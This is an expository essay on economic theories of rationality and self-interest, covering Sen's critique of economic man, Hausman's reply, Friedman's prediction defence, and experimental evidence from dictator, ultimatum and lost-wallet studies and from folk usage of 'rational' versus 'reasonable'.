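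Guilt complicates the definition. Suppose a woman keeps a promise from a sense of duty, but would have felt so guilty about breaking it that keeping it was also best for her. Sen suggests widening the definition to include her if she would still have kept the promise in some situation where breaking it was better for her. For example, would she have kept it if a pill could prevent the guilt? Sen admits that such questions are hard to answer, even about oneself.

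Sen also accepted that commitment makes little difference to most shopping, apart from rare cases such as a boycott of South African avocados. It matters more for public goods, such as parks and roads, which many people can use at once. Suppose a council asks residents how much a park would be worth to them and plans to charge them accordingly. A self-interested resident will understate the value and let others pay. Economists had designed ingenious schemes to make honesty serve residents' self-interest, but Sen doubted that people always give whichever answer benefits them most. To illustrate how they would behave if they did, he imagined a stranger asking a local man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and check for anything valuable.

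Work also depends on commitment. No employer can watch everything employees do, so every firm needs them to do some things that no reward or penalty covers.

### Rankings of rankings

In "Rational Fools", Sen argues that traditional economic theory has too little structure. It gives each person one preference ranking and expects this to represent the person's interests, welfare, actual choices and view of what ought to be done. Sen writes that a person with no use for these distinctions might be consistent but would be "a bit of a fool", and that the purely economic man is "close to being a social moron".

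Sen proposed that we also rank the rankings. He distinguishes four rankings of the things a person might do. For a woman who has £100 to spare and can give any part of it to charity, they could look like this.

| Ranking | What it represents | Option at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M | The morality she accepts | Give £100 |
| C | Her actual choices | Give £60 |
| A | Her own welfare, including sympathy | Give £20 |
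| B | Her own welfare, leaving out sympathy | Give nothing |

Sympathy accounts for the first £20 of her £60 donation, because helping makes her happier than keeping the money would have. Commitment accounts for the other £40, which she gives even though it lowers her own welfare. An observer who sees only the donation knows what comes first in ranking C, the ranking behind her actual choices, but nothing about the other three rankings, so Sen says that economists also need to use introspection and discussion. Her morality might order the rankings themselves, from best to worst, as M, C, A, B. She would then think that she ought to give more, but that what she does is better than following her own interest.

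People can rank rankings for other reasons. Sen's examples include "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" and a smoker's wish to enjoy smoking less. Little adds that such wishes can change what people do, since someone might order the vegetarian dish while still liking lamb more. Neither explains how people settle conflicts between their rankings. Sen says his structure is not yet a theory, and Little thinks nobody has a good account of how people combine principles, loyalties, fairness and self-interest in one decision.

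At the end of *Rational Fools*, Sen says that his criticisms concern the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act, and don't depend on how anyone defines "rational". He doesn't claim that people are especially noble when they depart from self-interest. For example, the firms in an industry may keep prices high partly because they trust each other, at their customers' expense.

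### Hausman's reply and the meaning of "preference"

In 2005, Daniel Hausman and the philosopher Philip Pettit replied to Sen in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. Hausman agrees that people sometimes act against their own welfare, but he denies Sen's claim that they then act against their preferences. He treats a preference as a total ranking that already includes moral commitments, so the woman who gives £60 has weighed her duty against her comfort and prefers, all things considered, to give.

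How far Sen's criticism holds depends on what an economist means by "preference". If it means a ranking by expected personal welfare, the criticism succeeds completely. The woman prefers, in this sense, to give £20 but gives £60, so a forecast based on her preferences would be wrong.

If "preference" means Hausman's total ranking, a person who acts from commitment is still doing what she prefers, so commitment is consistent with the theory of choice. But economists can't infer that she is better off because she got what she preferred, as they often do when they measure the benefit of a policy by what people would pay for it.

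If a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices, then her donation reveals a preference by definition. But the economist does not learn whether she acted from sympathy, commitment or a wish to impress her neighbours, so Sen's complaint about too little information still applies.

Hausman's terminology seems better. Sen said he had no strong views about the correct use of "preference", as long as nobody used it for both choice and welfare at the same time.

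A single total ranking can still mislead economists, though, even when everyone understands what it means, because it hides people's reasons. Two shoppers in the 1970s may both rank Spanish avocados above South African ones, one because of the taste and the other because of apartheid. When apartheid ends, only the second has a reason to change her mind. An economist who knew only their rankings couldn't have predicted this. Hausman can accept this point, since he wants economists to study how people form their preferences.

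### Acting on goals that are not one's own

Sen later made a more radical claim. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains it using three assumptions that Sen found in the standard model of economic man:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption and other features of their own life.
- Self-welfare goal: a person's only goal is their own welfare.
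- Self-goal choice: a person's choices serve only their own goals.

Gary Becker dropped the self-centred welfare assumption by letting one person's utility depend on another's consumption. A parent in his model may feed a child because the child's meal makes the parent happier. Osmani notes that this parent still has only one goal, personal welfare, and chooses only to promote it. The woman who gives £60 does not have a self-welfare goal, but she may still satisfy self-goal choice because helping the charity is a goal of hers.

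Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can have good reason to violate self-goal choice too. They may follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gives the example of a plane passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. A neighbour asks the passenger to lower the blind so he can see his screen to play a silly computer game. The passenger thinks the neighbour would do better to read the news, but lowers the blind anyway. According to Sen, the passenger respects the neighbour's goal without adopting it.

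Pettit accepts that a commitment can change a person's goals. But Sen also seems to believe that a commitment can displace them, so that the person acts on a goal that isn't theirs, and Pettit asks how anybody could do this. If the passenger wants to be considerate, then being considerate is one of the passenger's goals, and lowering the blind serves it. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside the passenger, lowering the blind doesn't express the passenger's own agency, but if it comes from inside, it hasn't displaced the passenger's goals. Cudd proposes a broader theory of agency that has room for both kinds of commitment.

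Pettit is right if a "goal" is whatever guides a person's action. But then nobody could act intentionally without pursuing their own goals, and we learn as little about people from self-goal choice as from the claim that everyone maximises their own utility. If a goal is something a person wants to bring about, self-goal choice has more content and Sen has a better case against it. Someone whose goal is that people keep their promises might break one promise to get two other people to keep theirs, but someone who follows the rule "keep your promises" would refuse. An economist could say that the second person's goal is "that I keep this promise now", but that is the rule rewritten as a goal. So Sen can keep his distinction between following a rule and promoting an outcome, though he hasn't shown that people can act on motives that aren't their own. His criticism of egoism doesn't need that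 stronger claim, because the woman who gives £60 is already a counterexample to egoism.

### The defence by prediction

Many economists would say that the assumption of self-interest doesn't have to be realistic as long as their predictions are good. Milton Friedman gave the standard version of this defence in a 1953 essay. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he were solving equations about angles and forces, and we can predict his shots that way even if he has never studied mathematics. In the same way, Friedman argued, economists can predict what firms do by assuming that they maximise profit. Competition makes these predictions more reliable, because firms that stray too far from maximising profit tend to lose money and close.

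This is a good defence for some markets. If the wholesale price of kettles rises by £2, shops will probably charge more for them, whether the owners want the profit for themselves or for charity, so an economist doesn't need to know their motives to predict the increase.

But success with kettles doesn't show that self-interest will predict how honestly residents value a park or how hard employees work when nobody is watching. Predictions can also fail because a policy changes people's motives. The economist Bruno Frey argued that rewards may crowd out other reasons for acting. For example, a boy may help at home because he is part of the family, but once his parents start paying him, he may help only for the money. If they stop paying, he may help less than he did before they started.

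When a prediction based on self-interest fails, economists can keep the assumption by adding a new pleasure to the model. If someone gives an honest answer that costs her money, they can say that she enjoys being honest. That is a real hypothesis if they can test it on her other choices. If they add the pleasure only because the prediction failed, they make egoism true by definition.

Nor can a perfect forecast of a charity's income show that giving makes the donors better off.

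In *On Economic Man*, Bensusan-Butt accepts that economists need a simplified model of people, which cannot be realistic, but questions whether they should model people as self-regarding, rational and well-informed. He considers what economics might look like if systematic studies of behaviour led to better models. Friedman's defence gives economists no reason to reject such a model if it predicts better.

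### From "consistent" to "selfish"

Economics students can easily get the impression that rational people are selfish, because lessons on consumer choice usually describe a person who ranks baskets of goods for her own use. Sen pointed out that economists use these baskets because a shopper directly controls them, not because anyone has found that she cares only about herself.

Professional economists can also blur the distinction between rationality and self-interest. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed one case in his October 2014 blog post *Rational != Self-interested* ("!=" means "does not equal"). He quoted the economist Chris House, who had written that the central tradition of economics, going back to Adam Smith, is that "allocations and decisions and choices are guided by self-interest". House added that consumers typically maximise utility, which he called "a purely subjective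 assessment of well-being", and that rationality means that people "make choices based on their own preferences".

House moves from self-interest to well-being and then to preference as if they were the same thing. The phrase "their own preferences" makes the shift easy to miss. A kind shopkeeper who refunds a tourist acts on his own preferences, but they aren't preferences for his own benefit. House may have meant "self-interest" in the broad sense that covers any goal a person has. His account of rationality would then be fine, but his claim about the tradition of economics would not be about selfishness. The broad sense would also be an odd one to use in describing Smith, who thought that we get our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, but also that people have sympathy for the well-being of others.

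Gelman replied that self-interest concerns a person's ends and rationality concerns the means, so any combination is possible. He gave an example of each combination.

| | Self-interested | Not self-interested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Investing in index funds for long-term gain | Giving thousands of dollars to a charity that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends |
| Irrational | Day trading on tips from websites aimed at suckers | Running into a burning building to save a goldfish that would have died in two days |

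The table separates rationality from selfishness, but its examples of irrationality don't fit the economist's definition. The day trader may have consistent preferences but false beliefs about the stock market. The goldfish's owner may have chosen the only means of saving it. If we call her irrational, it is because we think two more days of a goldfish's life aren't worth the risk, which is a criticism of her goal.

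One of Gelman's readers described a friend who gets annoyed when people ask how long his solar panels will take to pay for themselves. He says nobody asks that about a hot tub. He bought the panels to reduce his share of a problem, and was willing to pay for that.

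## What experiments show about selfishness

A sceptic could say that the man with the solar panels enjoys his neighbours' admiration, or that he would feel guilty without the panels. Everyday examples rarely settle this argument, because one act can bring several rewards. In an experiment, researchers can remove some of the rewards, for instance by keeping everyone anonymous, and see whether people still give up money.

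### The ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money, say £10, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who cares only about her own money will accept a penny, because a penny is more than nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer a penny and keep £9.99.

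Students hardly ever play like this. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that their most common offer is half, their average offer is 40% to 45%, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. A responder who refuses £2 gives it up to stop the proposer getting £8. Her choice isn't selfish in the economic sense, but it can still be consistent, because she may rank "nothing for either of us" above "£2 for me and £8 for him".

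The proposers' offers are weaker evidence. If responders refuse £2 half the time, a proposer who offers £2 keeps £4 on average, while one who offers £5 can expect to keep £5. So a selfish proposer with a realistic view of responders would also offer half, much as the far-sighted egoist refunds a regular customer.

The dictator game removes this motive, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. A purely selfish first player would give nothing. That is the most common choice among students, but on average they give 20% to 30% of the money. As *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* recounts, some economists at first called this sharing irrational. Others later used the games to measure how much people care about each other.

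### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players had been university students, who might share a culture of fairness that other people lack. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich found in 1996 that the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, made much lower offers than students. He and a team of economists and anthropologists then ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, and in most places the stakes were at least a day's wages.

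The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society had a majority of proposers who offered as little as possible. Responders varied even more. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers above 50%. In their villages, a large gift puts the receiver in debt, and the giver can call it in at an awkward time.

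These results count against the claim that people everywhere want only material gain. They are weaker evidence against using the economic man model for prediction, since it correctly predicted how responders behaved in about half of the societies.

To see whether proposers were only afraid of refusal, Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most. The average offer was higher than this in every society where they could make the estimate, though not always by a clear margin. Ordinary risk aversion couldn't explain the gap, but pessimism about which offers responders would refuse could. The team's dictator games are better evidence because recipients couldn't refuse. The Orma of Kenya, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane gave away 31%, 20% and 32% on average, and few or none in each group gave nothing.

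Offers were higher in societies whose members bought and sold more in markets, and in those where people's livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the immediate family. Together these two features accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. So people in the societies that traded most were, if anything, the least like economic man. But this doesn't show that trade makes people generous. The researchers ranked the societies on these features by discussing them with each other, and could not tell cause from effect. Within most societies, people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours.

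Low offers aren't always a sign of selfishness either. A member of the team argued on the website Evonomics that the games measure how people treat strangers when cash is involved, not their generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga father who keeps most of the money may be keeping it for his children.

### A choice offered in 125 countries

*Homo cooperans* (2026), a study in *Science* by Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva, Peter Andre and Felix Chopra, covers 101,123 people in 125 countries. According to the replication instructions by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026), each person could take either $100 (or its local equivalent) or only $70. If two people matched at random both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Someone who cared only about money would take the $100 whatever the other person did.

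*Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), a summary from SAFE, the German research institute where Andre works, reports that 69% took the $70. On average, people expected only 47% of their compatriots to take it. When the researchers told people how widely others shared their concern, cooperation rose modestly.

Cooperating cost little, though. Someone who thinks there is a 47% chance that the other person will cooperate gives up $30 for an average donation of 0.47 × $400 = $188. Anyone who values a dollar donated to the climate at more than about 16 cents should therefore take the $70. The choice also had real consequences only for randomly selected people, and in some countries it was hypothetical. So the study shows that most people aren't purely selfish, but many of them may care about the climate only a little.

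### The price of giving

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) tested whether people give money away consistently when the price of giving changes. The researchers asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. A token might be worth two points if the student kept it but only one if she passed it on, or the other way round. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, and giving the stranger one point cost the student between a quarter of a point and four points. Afterwards the researchers picked one decision at random and paid both people ten cents a point.

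GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a student picks outcome A when she could have had B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also picks B when she could have had C, she indirectly reveals that she likes A at least as much as C. When her choices reveal, directly or indirectly, that she likes one outcome at least as much as another, GARP requires that she never pick the second when she could have had the first with tokens to spare. Choices like these satisfy GARP if and only if a well-behaved utility function fits all of them.

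Here is what four kinds of people might do with 75 tokens. Their own points come first in each cell.

| Person | Keeping is worth 2, passing 1 | Keeping is worth 1, passing 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 150, 0 | 75, 0 |
| Wants equal shares | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Wants the largest total | 150, 0 | 0, 150 |
| Inconsistent | 30, 60 | 60, 30 |

The first three pass. The inconsistent person gives more when each point she gives uses up more of her own points. In each decision she could have had the outcome she chose in the other, with 15 tokens left over, so no utility function over the two people's points can explain both choices.

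Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and for all but four of those, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Andreoni and Miller considered just three violations serious. By contrast, someone choosing at random would have violated GARP 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% of the time with eleven.

Only 40 of the 176 students behaved perfectly selfishly. None of them can have violated GARP, because wanting more for themselves explains all their choices, so including them could make the givers look more consistent than they were. Of the 136 who gave something away, 118 had no violations and 133 had no serious ones. The consistent givers were rational in the economist's sense and unselfish in the ordinary one, so an economist who equates rationality with selfishness is mistaken about at least this group.

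The students who were kind shared in different ways. Twenty-five always split the points equally, while eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. In the last session, 34 students could also lower the value of everyone's points, including their own. Eight did so, mostly when the stranger stood to get more than they did. Four of the eight still made consistent choices, so a person can be rational, unselfish and spiteful at the same time.

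The test can't show why anyone gave, because a student who gave from sympathy and one who gave from what Sen calls commitment could have filled in their forms identically.

### Stakes, observers and the chance to take

People might act more selfishly when more than ten dollars is at stake. Henrich and colleagues reviewed ultimatum games with stakes as high as three months' income and found little change. Some American responders refused a fifth of $400. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested even higher stakes in poor villages in north-east India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of work. Almost nobody refused a low share of that sum. People seem willing to pay to punish unfairness, but only up to a point, as with most other things they want.

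People may also give because an experimenter will know if they don't. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% when giving a point meant losing one. In two experiments that Andreoni and Miller cite, even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and gifts averaged only 9% and 15%. The experiments differed in other ways, but observation probably accounts for a good part of the giving in dictator games, though apparently not all of it.

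In 2007, the economist John List found that dictators were less likely to give money when they could also take it. He gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to share or keep. About seven in ten dictators shared some of it. When List told other dictators that they could also take a dollar from the second player, only about a third gave anything. When they could take all $5, about one in ten gave anything.

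If dictators cared only about who ended up with how much, adding an option would change the choices of only those who picked it. Suppose someone gives a dollar when she can't take anything, but neither gives nor takes when she can take money. She is like Sen's guest, whose choice between two slices of cake depended on whether there was a third. To make her consistent, an economist must say that keeping all her money is a different option when she could have taken more. She may want to avoid acting selfishly, and what counts as selfish depends on what else she could have done.

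Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) mention a finding in *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* that dictators are less generous when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other player. Someone who cared only about the other player's welfare would want to know the effect.

This limits what Andreoni and Miller's result can show. Their students had stable preferences within one kind of decision, but those preferences might have looked quite different if the forms had allowed taking. Andreoni and Miller expected something like this, and suggested that preferences shift with the rules of a game and how anonymous it is. List's result still counts against the view that people are purely selfish, since economic man would have kept everything in the first version.

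### The lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment whose participants, unlike players in a dictator game, did not know they were being studied. Research assistants visited banks, hotels, theatres, post offices and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries and handed 17,303 wallets to employees. They said they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local money.

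An employee who contacts the owner of a lost wallet makes an effort and gives up the chance to keep any cash safely. A selfish employee therefore has more reason to stay silent when the wallet contains money. But employees reported 51% of the wallets with money and only 40% of those without. Reporting was more common with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15, and employees reported an even higher share of those.

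The researchers then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results, and offered a prize for accurate predictions.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Economists and the public both overestimate how strongly money tempts people. Both groups overestimated how often people would report finding an empty wallet and underestimated how often they would report one containing money. The economists' predictions were closer, but only 29% of them correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money, compared with 18% of the public.

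Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the results, because security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to the effect of money. Employees weren't keeping the cash and returning only the wallets either. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, over 98% of the money was still inside. People in surveys also didn't expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

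Employees were nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key. A key is useless to anyone but its owner, so this suggests some concern for the owner. But that concern probably doesn't fully explain why larger sums made people more honest. People in the surveys said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, and Cohn and colleagues think that a wish not to see oneself as a thief can outweigh the extra cash.

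Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, objects that the assistants set an example by handing the wallets in. The employees were also at work, where dealing with lost property may have been part of their job. Both could have raised reporting in general, but they apply to empty wallets as well as those with money, so they don't easily explain why money made people more honest. The finding contradicts the selfish model's prediction that people become less honest when dishonesty pays better. It doesn't show that most people are honest, since employees in the 40 countries failed to report about half the wallets containing money.

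### Helping to feel better

A psychological egoist could accept all of this and say that an employee returns a wallet to avoid feeling like a thief. On that view, her ultimate aim is still her own welfare, though not her wealth. To test such a claim, researchers have to separate helping someone from the inner rewards of helping.

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing whether people ever help others for unselfish reasons. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive a series of electric shocks. (She was an actress on videotape.) Elaine was clearly distressed, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that if they refused, they could leave without watching much more. Others would have to watch to the end. Batson also told some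 students that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, so that they would feel more empathy for her.

If people help only to end their own distress at the sight of suffering, they should help less when they can leave, however much empathy they feel. These are the shares of participants who offered to take the shocks.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seems different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
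| Elaine seems similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who felt less empathy left if they could, as the egoist predicts. Those who felt more empathy stayed and helped. Each group had only eleven students, but Batson found the same pattern in several later experiments.

An egoist has other explanations. A student might help because she expects to feel guilty or keep thinking about Elaine if she walks out. Batson therefore gave people good excuses for refusing, and those who felt strong empathy mostly helped anyway. Robert Cialdini, another psychologist, suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson replied with an experiment in which people expected something else to improve their mood, and again empathy led them to help. Cialdini later argued that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person. If so,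 it isn't clear that they are helping somebody else.

Batson could never rule out every egoistic motive, because a defender of egoism can always suggest another. But he turned a claim that people often make true by definition into a series of testable claims, and his experiments counted against several of them. Psychological egoism now looks doubtful. The experiments don't rule out predominant egoism, which allows for occasional sacrifices, and the students who let Elaine keep receiving shocks fit it quite well.

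### Economics students

Even if most people don't behave like economic man, studying economics may make them more like him. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for real money, up to $3 a game. The players met in groups of three and talked first, but never learned what the others had chosen. Economics majors defected 60% of the time and other students 39%. Part of the gap arose because more of the economics majors were men, who defected more often. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the estimated difference was about 17 percentage points.

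They also surveyed American professors about charity. About 9% of the economists gave nothing, compared with between 1% and 4% in other groups of disciplines. Economists as a whole still gave 91% of the amount predicted from their estimated incomes.

Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. In an earlier study of the ultimatum game, John Carter and Michael Irons concluded that economists were "already different when they begin their study of economics". Frank and colleagues thought training was part of the cause.

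Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accepted that economics students seemed less cooperative in games and questionnaires, but tested whether this held in real life. They left 64 stamped envelopes, each containing $10, in university classrooms. Students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. The sample was small, but the result was the opposite of what the games and questionnaires suggested. In reply, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, conceded that the evidence from outside the laboratory was ambiguous. They still argued that economics teaches students to expect selfishness, and that people who expect others to defect usually defect themselves.

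To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, researchers need to observe students before they have learned any economics. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* reports figures for more than 28,000 students in Switzerland, whose university asked them to contribute to funds for students in need. Overall, 62% of economics students gave at least once, compared with 69% of others. But there was already a gap among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, with 71% of economics students giving compared with 75% of others. So selection accounts for at least a good part of the overall gap.

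In *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) tracked students in four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much people change during a course with how much others change without it, so a student who was selfish from the start doesn't count as evidence that the course causes selfishness. They found no discernible effect on students' self-interest, whatever the course taught, and none on how selfish students expected others to be. An effect on those expectations is the first step in the argument that Frank and colleagues made in 1996.

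This is better evidence about the effect of teaching than a comparison of economics majors with everyone else. But students on an intermediate course have usually taken some economics already, and any effect may have come earlier or may take a whole degree to build up. For now, selection seems more likely to explain most of the difference.

Even the economics majors behaved very differently from economic man. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, Frank and colleagues let players promise each other to cooperate, but told them that nobody could enforce the promises. A selfish player would promise and then defect, but only 29% of the economics majors and 26% of the other students defected.

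## What ordinary speakers mean by rational and reasonable

A player who keeps an unenforceable promise to her own disadvantage isn't behaving like economic man, but would most people call her rational? Philosophers have usually answered such questions by consulting their own sense of the language. In a footnote in *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) considered what people usually mean when they call someone's pursuit of pleasure rational and not just impulsive. He suggested that the main part of this common notion may be that the person cares equally about every stage of their life.

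Sidgwick's remark is about how people use a word, so it can be tested, while whether people ought to have this equal concern is a question for philosophers. If he was right, people who describe a rational person should mention foresight or patience. They should also expect a rational person to wait for a larger benefit and call someone irrational for taking a smaller one sooner.

In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, the psychologists Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) examined whether people distinguish "rational" from "reasonable". They expected people to use "rational" much as in game theory, for someone who maximises preferences, and "reasonable" much as in law, for someone who is practical and takes account of others.

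### Describing a rational person

The researchers asked 239 people online for the first three words that came to mind about people who behave rationally, and about people who behave reasonably. The answers overlapped a good deal. Participants described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, and often used "rational" to describe reasonable people and vice versa. But they were more likely to call rational people logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair.

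The same participants rated how society sees rational people and reasonable people. They rated rational people higher on qualities such as confidence and independence, and reasonable people higher on warmth and lower on selfishness. Because this is only a comparison, it doesn't show that rational people are seen as very selfish.

Another 241 people judged how a rational person and a reasonable person would make a choice. They expected the rational person to search through the alternatives for the best one, and the reasonable person to be more willing to settle for one that was good enough.

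Grossmann and colleagues do not list foresight among their themes. They built the themes from the most frequent answers, so foresight should probably have appeared if it were the most prominent part of the common notion. Still, several themes, such as calmness, control of emotion and personal mastery, fit Sidgwick's contrast with impulse. A calm person is less likely to spend her pension on a whim, though calmness alone would not stop her from spending it. Nobody asked the participants specifically about the pursuit of pleasure, so their answers are only weak evidence against Sidgwick.

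### Nouns and articles in four languages

People may use a word differently when they aren't thinking about its meaning. The team therefore looked at the nouns that most often follow "rational" and "reasonable" in more than five billion words of English-language news. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis marked which nouns concerned an individual's attributes or benefits and which concerned the context of a decision. The team repeated this with American soap operas, US Supreme Court opinions, and books in Spanish and Portuguese. For Russian, the coders used a random sample of sentences.

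| Texts | "Rational": individual | "Reasonable": individual | "Rational": context | "Reasonable": context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-language news | 33% | 6% | 4% | 40% |
| American soap operas | 36% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 89% | 38% | 43% | 72% |
| Spanish, Portuguese and Russian | 45–70% | 15–18% | 5–14% | 43–56% |

The pattern is the same everywhere, although in the soap operas the difference in individual focus could be due to chance.

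Set phrases probably explain part of the difference in how people use "rational" and "reasonable". In Scientific American's *When "Reasonable" Trumps "Rational"*, members of the research team mention that "rational" is linked with "numbers", and "reasonable" with "care" and "accommodation". Rational numbers are fractions, so the phrase has nothing to do with good judgment, while "reasonable care" and "reasonable accommodation" are legal terms. The team included soap operas partly to avoid such specialised language, and the differences there were smaller than in the news.

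The coding also doesn't separate foresight, which is what Sidgwick was talking about, from dealing with other people. A noun counted as concerning context if it had to do with either other people or time. "Precaution", one of the team's examples, is about protecting the future, so it went into this category, but the percentages don't show how much of the category is foresight. If a lot of it is, then Sidgwick was right about the idea but wrong about the word, because ordinary speakers associate foresight more with "reasonable" than with "rational".

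Writers' choice between "the" and "a" also suggests that they assume a problem has one rational answer but may have several reasonable ones. In the news, "the" was 1.4 times as likely to come before phrases such as "rational thing to do" as before the same phrases with "reasonable", while "a" was 3.8 times as likely to come before the "reasonable" versions. This fits the idea that a rational person looks for the best option, while a reasonable person accepts a good one.

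### What people expect in games

In a dictator game with $10, people expected a reasonable person to give between 7% and 20% more, on average, than a rational person. The difference remained when each participant judged just one of the two, so it wasn't only a result of seeing the words side by side. When asked how much they would give, people named an amount between what they expected from a rational person and from a reasonable one.

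The researchers then described a prisoner's dilemma as a raffle and asked 387 people what a rational person would do, and then what a reasonable person would do.

| | Would defect | Would cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rational person | 197 | 190 |
| A reasonable person | 84 | 303 |

Nearly four in five people expected the reasonable person to cooperate. Everyone answered both questions in the same order, which may have encouraged different answers. The result in the first row is more surprising. A game theorist would expect a rational player to defect, yet almost half of the participants expected a rational person to cooperate. They may have thought that rational people care about others, or would see that both players do better if both cooperate. Some may have misunderstood the game. Whatever the reason, ordinary speakers don't all equate "rational" with "selfish".

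People also distinguish "reasonable" from "kind". In other studies, they rated a player in a prisoner's dilemma with two rounds. If she cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, people thought it more rational and more reasonable for her to defect in the second round than to cooperate again, but they didn't think it was kind. If she defected in the first round and the other player cooperated, people thought her about equally rational whether or not she defected again, but reasonable only if she switched to cooperating. So a reasonable person treats others fairly but doesn't let them take advantage of her.

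The words "rational" and "reasonable" make much less difference to what people say they would do themselves. In one study, 1,116 people recalled a time when somebody had acted either rationally or reasonably, then said how much of $10 they would give in a dictator game. The average was $3.96 in the "rational" group and $4.28 in the "reasonable" group. This 32-cent gap is small, since individual answers typically differed from the average by about $2. In the "rational" group, 14% said they would give nothing and 65% at least half, compared with 10% and 71% in the "reasonable" group. Participants earned 75 cents for taking part and only had to name an amount, so their answers are weaker evidence of generosity than gifts in games played for real money.

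In the paper, telling people to be rational or reasonable changed the amount they intended to give by only about 5%. The article in Scientific American makes the effect sound larger by saying that most people told to be rational shared little or nothing, while most people told to be reasonable shared half.

### Rational on whose behalf?

Grossmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary speakers understand rationality as maximising one's preferences. Their games don't quite show this, because people can prefer to share. The consistent givers in Andreoni and Miller's experiment maximised their preferences by giving money away. If people expect a rational dictator to keep more of the $10, they expect her to put more weight on her own money, like economic man, and not just to have consistent preferences.

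But the same paper contains evidence that self-interest isn't essential to the ordinary meaning either. The researchers asked people to choose representatives for games, negotiations and legal disputes. One question was whether they would rather have an attorney known for being very rational or very reasonable. Overall, people were more likely to want a rational person on their own side and a reasonable person on the other side. They wanted an attorney who would pursue their interests effectively, as Wicksteed's trustee does when he bargains hard for the orphans, not one who would look after himself at their expense.

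In another example, from the Scientific American article, the researchers suggest that giving your spouse cash for a birthday is rational but not reasonable. The giver's mistake is to treat a birthday as a problem of getting the most useful thing for a given sum. This isn't selfish, since the spouse can spend the money on anything.

A later preprint, *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, found that the distinction matters even when nobody's interests are at stake. Its four studies had 2,130 English-speaking Western participants and 697 Mandarin-speaking Chinese participants. Participants regarded both rationality and reasonableness as common forms of sound, deliberate judgment. They preferred rational people for jobs with well-defined tasks and reasonable people for jobs that require interpretation.

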